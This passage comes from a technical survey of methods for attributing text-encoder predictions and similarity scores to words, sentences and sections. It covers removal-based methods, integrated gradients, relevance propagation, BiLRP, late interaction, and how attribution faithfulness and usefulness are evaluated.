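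They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained on single words. If an analyst "removes" a word by replacing it with the mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, every explanation depends on the classifier's prediction for that token. The token never appeared among the labelled examples, so its prediction depends heavily on the random starting weights and the training settings.

### Masking, replacing and retraining

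Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the texts given to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so a smaller fall suggests a less disruptive method.

| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | other tokens cannot draw on it | among the two best |
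| Mask token | the placeholder takes its place | among the two best |
| Deletion | the text closes up | up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking with RoBERTa on SST-2, a sentiment dataset |
| Zero vector | its input vector becomes all zeros | up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token with BERT on SST-2 |
| Averaging over replacements | a language model suggests words to fill the gap | often over 10 points worse |

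Both of the best methods have practical limits. Attention masking requires access to the encoder's internals, and if the encoder uses mean pooling, the analyst must also leave the masked tokens out of the average. Only encoders trained to fill in hidden words have a mask token, and many encoders built from generative models lack one.

Replacing a unit can leave a more natural text than deleting it, but the new words add their own meaning. If a language model replaces "halved" with "raised" in "The drug halved the death rate", the change in score measures the contrast between the two words. For similarity scores, this contrast may be what the analyst wants. *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (2026) describes a method that replaces short word sequences in one sentence and looks for the largest gain in cosine similarity to another. If a replacement raises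 the similarity from 0.6 to 1.0, the replaced words get a gain of 0.4.

Training the model on shortened texts is more effective. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with 50–95% of its tokens removed and kept the original label. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened texts and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Someone who trains only a head could do the same with vectors of shortened documents, using little compute, but the explanations would then apply to the new head, not the one that made the original prediction.

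Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that removing parts of an input can push predictions systematically towards one class. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, trained so that predictions for altered inputs match those for the originals. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did, while replacement gave inconsistent results.

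For a head with a single logit, such a correction can only scale and shift the scores. Applying the same order-preserving correction to every text with one sentence removed does not change the leave-one-out ranking. The training target is also debatable, because removing decisive evidence should change a prediction.

Deletion also shifts the position of every later unit. If the first sentence is deleted, the second moves to the start, where encoders tend to give text more weight. The first sentence's score then reflects both the loss of its content and the second sentence's move. Attention masking avoids this by leaving positions unchanged. If the document exceeds the encoder's length limit, deletion can also bring in text that was previously cut off. Truncating the document to the limit before deleting any units prevents this.

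### Searching from sections down to phrases

Scoring every phrase in a long document takes a lot of computation, and most phrases will not matter. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a method for explaining summaries and answers written by language models. MExGen scores large units first and splits only those with high scores.

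MExGen splits a sentence into phrases by starting at the main verb of the sentence's dependency tree. Each branch of at most ten tokens becomes a phrase, and longer branches are split again in the same way. The word at the top of each split becomes a separate phrase. A second pass rejoins noun phrases and attaches some single words to their neighbours. In "It did not cause the liver damage that ended an earlier trial", everything from "the liver" onwards fits into one phrase, and the second pass can attach "not" to "cause".

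MExGen limits itself to scoring methods whose cost grows in proportion to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out needs one altered text per unit.
- C-LIME, a version of LIME, uses about ten altered texts per unit and removes at most three units from each.
- L-SHAP, a local version of Shapley values, considers only the two units on either side and combines at most two of them with the unit it scores. That takes up to 22 altered texts per unit.

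Suppose a document has 40 sentences of five phrases each. C-LIME needs about 400 encodings to score the sentences. MExGen can then split the top three into 15 phrases and score these alongside the other 37 sentences, which takes about 520 more. Scoring all 200 phrases from the start would take about 2,000 encodings.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on 100 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and on 200 questions from the SQuAD dataset. They removed the highest-ranked units first and measured how much the model's output changed as they removed up to 20% of the tokens. Higher numbers in the table mean the ranking found more influential text. PartitionSHAP is the default method for text in the SHAP software.

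| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 |

Leave-one-out scores at most 3.4 points below C-LIME and needs about a tenth of the computation. However, the test also removes text, so it has the same problem with unnatural inputs. The researchers also tried filling the gaps with words from BERT, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

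MExGen's splitting, refinement and limits on computation work unchanged for document embeddings. Because generative models output text, MExGen also has to turn each output into a number, for instance by measuring its similarity to the original output. This step is unnecessary for document embeddings, since a logit or cosine similarity is already a number. The results in the table come from generative models and may not hold for an encoder with a head.

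The shortcuts also make repeated facts harder to find. If two of 40 sentences state the same fact, three randomly chosen sentences include both less than 0.4% of the time, so C-LIME would score both close to zero. L-SHAP misses the repetition unless the sentences are at most two positions apart. With such low scores, MExGen would leave both sentences unsplit. Starting with sections has a similar weakness, because a section with one strongly positive and one strongly negative sentence can have a total score near zero.

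### Shapley values for long documents

Several recent methods reduce the computation needed for Shapley values by grouping units. *SCAR* (2025) divides a reward model's score for a generated text among the text's parts, which can come from a grammatical parse. It uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for units that belong to groups. When the method scores a sentence, it considers subsets of that sentence's own section but includes or removes every other section as a whole. For 40 sentences in eight sections of five, this reduces the number of subsets from 1.1 trillion to at most 32,768.

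*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses embeddings to simplify the calculation when the units are whole documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) chooses a scoring rule that makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. It breaks a generated answer into key points and has a language model rate how well each source supports each point. To value a set of sources, it takes the highest rating for each point and adds these ratings up. Sentences A, B and C fit this rule, with the fall in deaths as one point and the hospitals as another. Lundberg and Lee had shown that the Shapley values of a maximum over M inputs take only about M² steps to compute. But these values explain the language model's ratings, and an encoder may combine the same sentences differently.

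Chen and colleagues encode each sentence only once. A small network then transforms the sentence vectors, adds them up and computes a score from the sum. Removing a sentence means leaving its vector out of the sum, so scoring thousands of subsets takes little compute, and the encoder never processes a text with missing sentences. Like other models that encode sentences separately, this one loses the context between them.

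For very long inputs to generative models, *TracLLM* (2025) searches in layers, scoring groups of text and keeping the best ones for the next layer. It proves that Shapley values guide this search toward important passages in two cases, when any one of those passages is enough to produce the output and when the output needs all of them. In both cases, every group that contains an important passage has a Shapley value above zero. Leave-one-out would give two groups a score of zero if each contained the same decisive fact. The proof covers outputs that either occur or don't, so it doesn't guarantee this for a logit, where positive and negative sentences in one group can cancel out.

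## Tracing a score back through the encoder to the units

Removal methods use only the encoder's inputs and outputs. An analyst who has the encoder's weights can instead leave the text whole and trace the score back through the layers. The methods that take the least computation need one forward pass and one backward pass, however many units the text has.

### Final token vectors and input words

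The simplest approach traces the score back only to the encoder's last layer. With mean pooling, no rescaling and a linear head, the final vector hₜ of token t contributes exactly w·hₜ/T to the logit. But as with "The drug did not work", these terms show the positions where attention has put the information, which can differ from the positions of the words it came from.

A toy encoder takes "not good" as input and represents each word by one number, x for "not" and y for "good". Each number is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is replaced by padding, a token without content. The last layer outputs 0 at the position of "not" and y(1 − 2x) at the position of "good", and the score is the sum of the two. "Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. Splitting the score of "not good" by position in the last layer assigns −1 to "good" and 0 to "not", even though "good"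 would raise the score if "not" were missing.

To attribute the score to input words, a method has to trace it back to the vectors that the encoder looks up before the first layer, because each of these depends only on its own token and position.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a score measures how fast the score changes when an input number changes slightly. Multiplying each input number by its gradient gives a quick attribution, known as gradient × input. In the toy encoder, the gradients at "not good" are −2 for x and −1 for y, so the attributions are −2 and −1. They sum to −3, although the score is −1, because the gradients change between the full text and an empty one.

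Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα

Here f is the score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In the toy encoder, with padding as the baseline, both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which averages −1. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so it averages 0. So "not" gets −1 and "good" gets 0, the same as their Shapley values.

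Adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change in the score, so the attributions always satisfy

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(r)

In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over N points, and the gap between the two sides of this equation measures the error.

The attributions depend on the baseline. *Interpretability Analysis of Domain Adapted Dense Retrievers* (Yüksel, 2025) uses padding tokens, following the usual advice that a baseline should carry no information and score zero. But a prediction head may not give padding a score of zero. If a text of padding has a logit of −0.4 and the document has a logit of 0.8, the attributions sum to 1.2.

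Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They object that an analyst who doesn't already know the right explanation has no criterion for choosing the baseline or the number of steps. Like deleting words, the method also gives the encoder inputs unlike those it processed in training, such as a vector halfway between padding and "vaccine", which belongs to no word.

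### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no baseline. It starts with the score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each of those shares among the numbers one layer further down, until it reaches the input. If number i in one layer contributes zᵢⱼ to number j in the next, its share of the relevance R is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) ] Rⱼ

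where zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to j, and ε is a tiny number with the same sign as zⱼ that prevents division by zero. Suppose a number receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, for a total of 2. If its relevance is 4, the inputs get 6 and −2, which again sum to 4. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the effect of ε and whatever the rule assigns to the network's constants.

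*Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to apply LRP to text. Its classifier sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80.2% accuracy. The classifier represented each word by a fixed vector of 300 numbers, applied 800 filters to every pair of neighbouring words, and kept the highest value of each filter. A linear layer turned these values into topic scores. LRP gave a relevance to each number in a word's vector, and the sum of these relevances was the word's score.

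The scores were tested by setting the vectors of chosen words to zero and classifying the posts again. For correctly classified posts, removing the words with the highest relevance reduced accuracy faster than removing words with large squared gradients or random words. For misclassified posts, removing the words with the lowest relevance for the true topic raised accuracy. Squared gradients couldn't identify such words because a square is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a topic.

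In a follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) compared the network with a linear classifier that used weighted word counts and was almost as accurate, at 80.1%. When the topic was medicine, the linear classifier gave large positive or negative scores to words such as "the" and "of". For posts about space, the network gave relevance to "weightlessness", which never occurred in the training posts, because the word's vector resembles those of related words.

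They also proposed an index of how explainable a classifier is. They weighted the words of each post by relevance, added them up to form a new document vector, and measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the topic from these vectors. Accuracy was 81% with the network's relevance scores and 80% with the linear classifier's. For the network's word vectors, it was 68% with weights based on how rare each word is and 62% without weights. But they computed relevance for whichever topic the classifier predicted, so the new vectors partly encode that prediction. The index may therefore reflect the classifier's accuracy as much as the quality of its explanations.

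### Relevance propagation in transformers

The redistribution rule covers sums, which were enough for most of the 2016 network. Transformers also multiply attention weights by token vectors, both of which depend on the text, and they normalise vectors by dividing by the standard deviation. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes an early version of LRP for transformers, but it stopped at the attention heads because it was meant to find out which heads mattered.

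Two newer versions trace relevance all the way to the input. CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, so all relevance flows through the token vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product and traces the attention weights' half back to the tokens that determined those weights.

The table shows the methods applied to the toy encoder. The factor 1 − 2x acts as the attention weight, although real attention weights are never negative.

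| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer split | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| AttnLRP | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The AttnLRP scores sum to −1.5 because AttnLRP assigns the remaining 0.5 to the constant in 1 − 2x. CP-LRP assigns no relevance to "not" because it affects the score only through the factor that CP-LRP holds constant. In a real encoder, CP-LRP would assign "not" relevance through its own token vector, but none for its influence on the attention weights.

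*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets half the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives every factor 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Integrated gradients also avoids the problem, because it depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it.

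On BERT classifiers for two sentiment datasets, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP. Holding the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. They suspect the softmax is partly responsible, because it spreads attention evenly when its inputs are all zero, so relevance goes to tokens that provided no evidence. But AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP on tests that insert or delete words in order of their scores. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because it gives repeated facts a score of zero.

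Arras and colleagues (2025) show that both versions can run as gradient × input with modified gradients, which takes a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this shortcut to find which past values a forecasting model relies on. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents an implementation designed to work with any architecture, which passes relevance through the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients.

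Other methods trace contributions forwards. GlobEnc combines attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply, layer by layer. DecompX splits every token vector into parts that come from different input tokens and carries these parts through all components of the encoder. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on a BERT encoder to decide which words of a prompt to keep, then gave the shortened prompts to Llama 3 8B.

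| Prompt | Classification accuracy | Reasoning problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95% | 79% |
| Top 80% of tokens, GlobEnc | 94% | 50% |
| Top 80% of tokens, DecompX | 94% | 65% |
| Top 50% of tokens, GlobEnc | 92% | 15% |
| Top 50% of tokens, DecompX | 87% | 27% |

The better method depends on the task, even though both explain the same encoder. The test also can't show which method is more faithful, because one model produced the scores and another answered the questions.

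### From token scores to unit scores

These methods produce a score for each number in each input vector. Adding the scores within a token's vector gives the token's score, and adding the token scores within a phrase, sentence or section gives that unit's score. If the token scores add up to the prediction, so do the unit scores, and a section's score is the sum of its sentences' scores.

Summing the token scores in each unit favours long units, while averaging them favours short ones. For example, a sentence of 40 tokens scoring 0.02 each has a higher sum than a sentence of 4 tokens scoring 0.1 each (0.8 against 0.4), but a lower average (0.02 against 0.1). The sum indicates how much of the prediction a sentence accounts for, and the average measures how concentrated the evidence in it is. The averages add up to the prediction only after each is multiplied by the number of tokens in its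 unit.

The same choice between summing and averaging arises for words. If the encoder splits "tumours" into two tokens with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, the word gets 0.4 as a sum and 0.2 as an average. A single-token word with a score of 0.3 would rank below "tumours" with sums and above it with averages.

Some analysts add up the absolute values of token scores so that positive and negative scores don't cancel. This makes the effect of length worse, because noise no longer cancels either. Forty tokens with random scores of 0.01 or −0.01 typically sum to between −0.1 and 0.1, but their absolute values always sum to 0.4.

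Part of the score may not belong to any unit. Many encoders add special tokens at the start and end of a text, and these can also receive relevance. An analyst who wants the contributions to sum to the score should report the special tokens' share separately, along with any part due to the baseline or the network's constants.

### Pairs of units in a similarity score

Similarity scores need attributions for pairs of units, because each score is a product of two document vectors. Suppose each document vector is the sum of one vector per unit, with (2, 1) and (0, 1) for the units of the first text and (1, 0) and (1, −1) for those of the second. The document vectors are (2, 2) and (2, −1), and their dot product is 2. Multiplying out the sums splits it into four parts:

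| | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The unit (0, 1) lowers the similarity by 1 here, but it would raise the similarity to a text that contained (1, 1) instead of (1, −1).

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derive such a table for real encoders. A Siamese, or twin, encoder processes two texts with the same weights and compares the resulting vectors. Applying integrated gradients to every coordinate k of the document vector e gives a matrix that the researchers call an integrated Jacobian:

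J_ki = ∫₀¹ ∂e_k/∂xᵢ(r + α(a − r)) dα

Here a is the input for the first text and r its reference, the equivalent of a baseline. By the sum property of integrated gradients, the document vector of a differs from that of r by exactly

e(a) − e(r) = J(a − r)

The same holds for the second text b, with its reference r′ and its matrix J′. Multiplying the two differences gives

(e(a) − e(r))·(e(b) − e(r′)) = Σᵢⱼ (a − r)ᵢ (JᵀJ′)ᵢⱼ (b − r′)ⱼ

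Each term on the right corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each text. Adding up the terms for two tokens gives the attribution of that token pair, and adding up the attributions of all token pairs between two sentences gives the attribution of the sentence pair.

The left side is not yet the similarity of a and b. Writing sim for the dot product, it expands to

sim(a, b) − sim(a, r′) − sim(r, b) + sim(r, r′)

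The last three terms vanish if both references have the zero vector as their embedding. The exact version of the method does this by using padding as the reference and subtracting the padding's vector from every embedding. It must also replace cosine similarity with the dot product, because a zero vector has no direction. Both changes alter the similarities, so the encoder needs further training.

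Möller and colleagues tested the adjusted encoders on a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Adjusting their best encoder lowered the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and the ratings, multiplied by 100, from 87.6 to 85.9. However, the attributions explain the dot product, for which the adjusted encoder reached only 82.6.

The approximate version works with existing encoders without extra training. Opitz and colleagues report that its attributions correlate sufficiently with the exact ones, but they may not add up to the similarity. For example, suppose all vectors have length one and both texts use the same reference. If the texts have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the reference, the attributions sum to 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 1, or 1.6.

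### How far back the attributions reach

The exact version is accurate only if the average over N points is close to the integral. For the best encoder, S-MPNet, the sum of the attributions to layer 9's token vectors differed from the similarity score by about 0.005 with 50 points. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points to reach an error of about 0.002. For earlier layers, the error had not started to converge at 2,500 points, the most that Möller and colleagues could run. An encoder based on RoBERTa was easier to explain, with an error of about 0.01 even for attributions to the input words.

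The practical choice for S-MPNet was therefore an intermediate layer, where attention has already mixed the token vectors. The researchers argue that these vectors still correspond to input tokens and their contexts. But an attribution to "good" at layer 9 may include the effect of a "not" that attention mixed in at an earlier layer.

Tracing the score back even a few layers revealed more negative contributions. In one sentence pair, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of its sentence, and it had a negative contribution at layers 7 and 11 but not at the output. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, 38% of the attributions to layer 11 were negative, compared with about 5% at the output, so a reader who saw only the output layer would find many matches and hardly any mismatches.

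Showing only the largest attributions can mislead too. The top 5% of token pairs summed to 77% of the similarity score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. For some sentences, the remaining pairs must have cancelled much of what the top pairs added. The researchers had to include 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

### BiLRP

BiLRP builds the same kind of table from relevance propagation. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, applied it to text encoders. It runs LRP once for each coordinate of the two document vectors, which gives every token i of text a a relevance Rₖᵢ for coordinate k. The score of a token pair is then

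Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rₖᵢ(a) Rₖⱼ(b)

This replaces the integrated gradients of each coordinate with its LRP scores. It requires no reference text or further training, but the constants in the network absorb some relevance, so the pair scores don't add up exactly. Vasileiou and Eberle also hold the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does.

For most sentence pairs, nobody knows the correct table, so the researchers trained a BERT encoder to predict how many nouns two sentences share. In this task, only pairs of identical nouns should matter. The encoder's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences. The researchers computed the cosine between each method's table and the ideal one. BiLRP averaged 0.81, direct matching of token vectors 0.67, and a method based on second derivatives 0.62. However, the ideal table describes the task, and an encoder that makes some mistakes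 may not follow it exactly.

In tests on ordinary sentence pairs, the researchers started from an empty text and added tokens in order of their BiLRP scores. The text's vector approached that of the full sentence faster than it did with the orders from the other methods.

BiLRP also revealed matches with no useful meaning. For BERT with mean pooling and no training on similarity, the strongest positive contribution came from the special tokens that mark the ends of the two sentences. In one German example, the article "eine" in one sentence matched "eine" in the other. On biomedical texts, an encoder trained for similarity relied on pairs such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "tumor" with "cancer". Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that matching words may be enough for very similar sentences but not for telling apart sentences that differ by a negation.

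### Late interaction

ColBERT, a search model, makes the matching part of the score. It keeps one vector for every token instead of pooling them, and the query and the passage interact only after the encoder has processed each one. This is why the approach is known as late interaction. For every query token t, ColBERT finds the passage token s with the most similar vector and adds up these similarities:

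sim(query, passage) = Σₜ maxₛ qₜ·cₛ

The score needs no separate explanation method, because each query token contributes exactly the similarity of its best match. In the pollen example, a user could see which word of the passage the token for "exposure" matched.

However, these matches are between final token vectors, so they have the same problem as the last-layer split. The sum divides the score exactly among positions but not among input words, and two tokens may match only because their contexts are similar.

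An ordinary encoder with mean pooling allows a similar display. If its vectors have not been scaled, the dot product of two document vectors is the average of the dot products of all pairs of final token vectors. This split is also exact and has the same weakness. A ColBERT display, by contrast, explains ColBERT's ranking, not that of a search engine that stores one vector per document.

Opitz and colleagues recommend ColBERT when users need a quick view of what matched, and attribution methods such as BiLRP when the search engine must keep a single vector. When users need to measure how far they can trust the explanation, they suggest the exact version of integrated Jacobians, since its error is known.

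### Explaining what further training changed

Yüksel used integrated gradients to study how search encoders change when adapted to a new field. The original encoder was trained on web searches from MS MARCO. The adapted encoders were trained further on documents from the new field, paired with artificial queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, adaptation raised the search score from 0.65 to 0.72 on coronavirus papers and from 0.27 to 0.37 on questions about finance.

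The method scores the query and the document separately. To score the query's tokens, it replaces the query with padding and leaves the document unchanged. It then does the reverse to score the document's tokens. Each set of scores sums to the original similarity minus the similarity that remains when that text is padding, so the two sets are separate explanations and shouldn't be added together. Neither set shows which query word a document word matched.

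Yüksel also summed each token's scores over the top 25 documents for a query. In a question about protecting savings from inflation, "hedge" and "gold" had more weight after adaptation, while the original encoder had emphasised "is" and "french". Some changes are harder to explain. In a query about complications of covid, "complications" lost weight and "what" gained it. Summing over documents favours tokens that occur often, just as summing over tokens favours long sentences.

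The clearest result is for a larger unit, the title. Yüksel picked a random relevant paper for each coronavirus query and summed the scores of the tokens in its title. The total was clearly negative for the original encoder and positive for the adapted one. During adaptation, each document began with its title, while the passages in MS MARCO had no titles. The adapted encoder may have learned that titles are informative, or just that the beginning of a document is. Moving the titles to the end would help distinguish these explanations.

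Yüksel describes the study as an initial one. Apart from the title test, it relies on a close reading of a small sample of queries, and it doesn't compare integrated gradients with other methods.

### Computing cost

Explaining one logit takes little compute because it is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to every input. A similarity table requires the gradients of every coordinate of both document vectors. The table below assumes 768-dimensional vectors and, for methods that use a path, 50 points along it.

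| Method | Explains | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input or LRP | one logit | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | one logit | 50 |
| BiLRP | one pair of texts | 1,536 |
| Integrated Jacobians | one pair of texts | 76,800 |
| ColBERT | one pair of texts | none |

Software can run many of these passes in parallel. BiLRP took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes per sentence pair on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. An encoder with 4,096 coordinates would need more than five times as many passes.

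Memory can be a tighter limit, because a full Jacobian has one entry for each pair of document coordinate and input number. For an abstract of 300 tokens with 512 numbers each, that is 118 million entries, and the total grows with the length of the text.

Larger units reduce both storage and computation. An analyst who only wants sentence scores can add up each sentence's entries as the software computes them and store one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. These vectors sum to e(a) − e(r), so their dot products with the sentence vectors of another text give the sentence-pair scores, and their dot products with w give the attributions for any linear head. Forward-mode differentiation, which tracks the effect of an input change forward to the output, can compute each sentence's vector directly. For 40 sentences and 50 points, that takes 2,000 passes per document instead of 38,400. As with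 removal methods, an analyst can store the results and reuse them for new queries.

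## Whether explanations by larger units are better

Scoring sentences takes less computation than scoring words, and the results are easier to read, but neither advantage makes the scores faithful. Even faithful scores can confuse readers. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, by Qu, Arguello and Wang, discusses a classifier for which the word "problems" is a sign of a positive product review. Highlighting the word may be faithful, but a reader would probably understand "no problems" more easily. Researchers therefore need to test faithfulness separately from how sensible or useful people find an explanation.

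### How to test an explanation

Deletion tests remove units in order of their attributions, starting with the highest, and record how fast the model's score falls. The results form a deletion curve. A common summary of it is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define for N units as

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f(all units) − f(all but the top i units) ]

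where i runs from 1 to N. Suppose a document has a score of 1, to which its four units add 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in that order lowers the score by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, so the AOPC is 0.75. A wrong ranking would give a lower value.

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts in which people marked the evidence for each label, introduced two related measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls without the text that the explanation highlights, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only that text. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

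Randomisation tests change the model instead of the text. In one version, researchers train two models that differ only in their random starting weights. If the models make the same predictions, similar explanations count as a success. This can be too strict, because faithful explanations should differ if the two models reach those predictions differently. In another version, researchers replace trained weights with random ones, and the explanation should change. A third test, repeatability, compares several runs on the same model and text, which matters for methods that sample at random.

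Studies with people can measure whether highlights help readers label a text, or whether they match the evidence people would choose. These tests don't show whether the model used the highlighted text.

### An early comparison of words and sentences

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) applied most of these tests to both words and sentences. Their classifiers averaged an encoder's final token vectors and passed the average to a small network with one hidden layer. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each.

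| Texts | Task | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 film reviews | positive or negative | 232 words, 10 sentences | 92–95% |
| 14,438 medical abstracts | one of five types of condition | 184 words, 8 sentences | 60–65% |
| 41,460 Wikipedia articles | promotional or neutral | 2,603 words, 117 sentences | 94–96% |

For 1,000 test texts, the researchers computed SHAP values of the tokens and, separately, of whole sentences. They took the top quarter of each list and compared lists by their Jaccard overlap, the number of units in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For instance, if one list contains sentences A and B and another contains B and C, their overlap is 1/3.

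The table shows the median difference between the overlap for sentences and the overlap for tokens, multiplied by 100. Each range covers the four encoders.

| Lists compared | Sentences do better if the difference is | Reviews | Abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained models | positive | 5 to 22 | 9 to 17 | −25 to −4 |
| Trained model and one with a random head | negative | −17 to 14 | −17 to 2 | −44 to −6 |
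| Ten runs of SHAP on one model | positive | 12 points or more throughout: 62 to 67 | 25 to 65 | 12 to 36 |

Sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first test, 10 of 12 on the second and all 12 on the third. However, on the Wikipedia articles, which were by far the longest texts, tokens did better on the first test with every encoder.

The results also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, the researchers scored each sentence by adding up its token scores. Sentences still did better than tokens on most of the reviews and abstracts in the first test, but tokens did better in 10 of 12 cases in the second.

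### What short lists do to the overlap

The second test is much easier to pass with sentences than with tokens, because a quarter of a ten-sentence text is only two or three sentences. Two lists of two sentences chosen at random from ten have nothing in common 62% of the time, and two lists of three have nothing in common 29% of the time. Random lists of tokens nearly always overlap, because each contains dozens of tokens. With BERT on the film reviews, the trained model and the one with a random head had no top sentence in common in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. Zafar and colleagues count this in favour of sentences, but random sentence lists would give a similar result.

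Chance can't explain the result of the first test in the same way. The two trained BERT models had identical top sentences for 53% of the reviews, while random lists would be identical about 2% of the time at most. The comparison is still unfair to tokens, whose lists were never identical, because two lists for a 300-token review would have to agree on all 75 tokens. A fairer comparison would subtract the overlap expected by chance for each type of unit.

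The repeatability result mostly reflects the amount of sampling. SHAP used 2,048 samples plus two for each unit. For ten sentences, that is 2,068 samples, about twice the 1,024 possible subsets. For 300 tokens, it is 2,648 samples out of about 10⁹⁰ possible subsets, to estimate thirty times as many values.

When the researchers instead added up token SHAP values within each sentence, the sentence lists varied more between runs than the token lists in 8 of 12 cases. The gain in repeatability therefore comes from removing whole sentences, which leaves SHAP fewer values to estimate, and not from grouping the results by sentence. Consistent with this explanation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings from Shapley-type methods become less stable as texts get longer, with a clear decline even at 20 tokens.

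### What highlights do for readers

Zafar and colleagues also asked people on the crowdsourcing site Toloka to label film reviews and excerpts from Wikipedia articles. One group saw plain text, one saw highlighted words and one saw highlighted sentences. Each person labelled 50 texts, and the times are averages for all 50.

| Highlights | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, time | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, time |
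|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2,111 s | 62% | 2,292 s |
| Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 61% | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 65% | 2,047 s |

The researchers' tests don't support their conclusion that sentences are significantly more effective than words. When they compared accuracy with words and with sentences, they got p = 0.03 on the reviews, above the threshold of 0.017 they set to allow for several comparisons, and p = 0.10 on Wikipedia. On the reviews, people did best with no highlights.

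Even these p-values are probably too low. The tests treat all 2,150 labels for the reviews and 1,950 for Wikipedia as independent, but each person gave 50 labels, so each group had only 12 to 15 people. A few careless or slow participants could have changed the result. The large difference in time on the Wikipedia task could also be due to chance, since times varied widely within each group.

Highlighting a sentence can also help simply by drawing attention to more text. To prevent this, Zafar and colleagues highlighted 10% of the words in both conditions and cut off any sentence that exceeded the limit. In a review of average length, that is 23 words, or about one sentence. The limit makes the comparison fairer but could cut off a sentence before its main point. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an earlier study that kept the amount of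 highlighting constant by marking exactly three words in every text.

### Why deletion tests favour one size or the other

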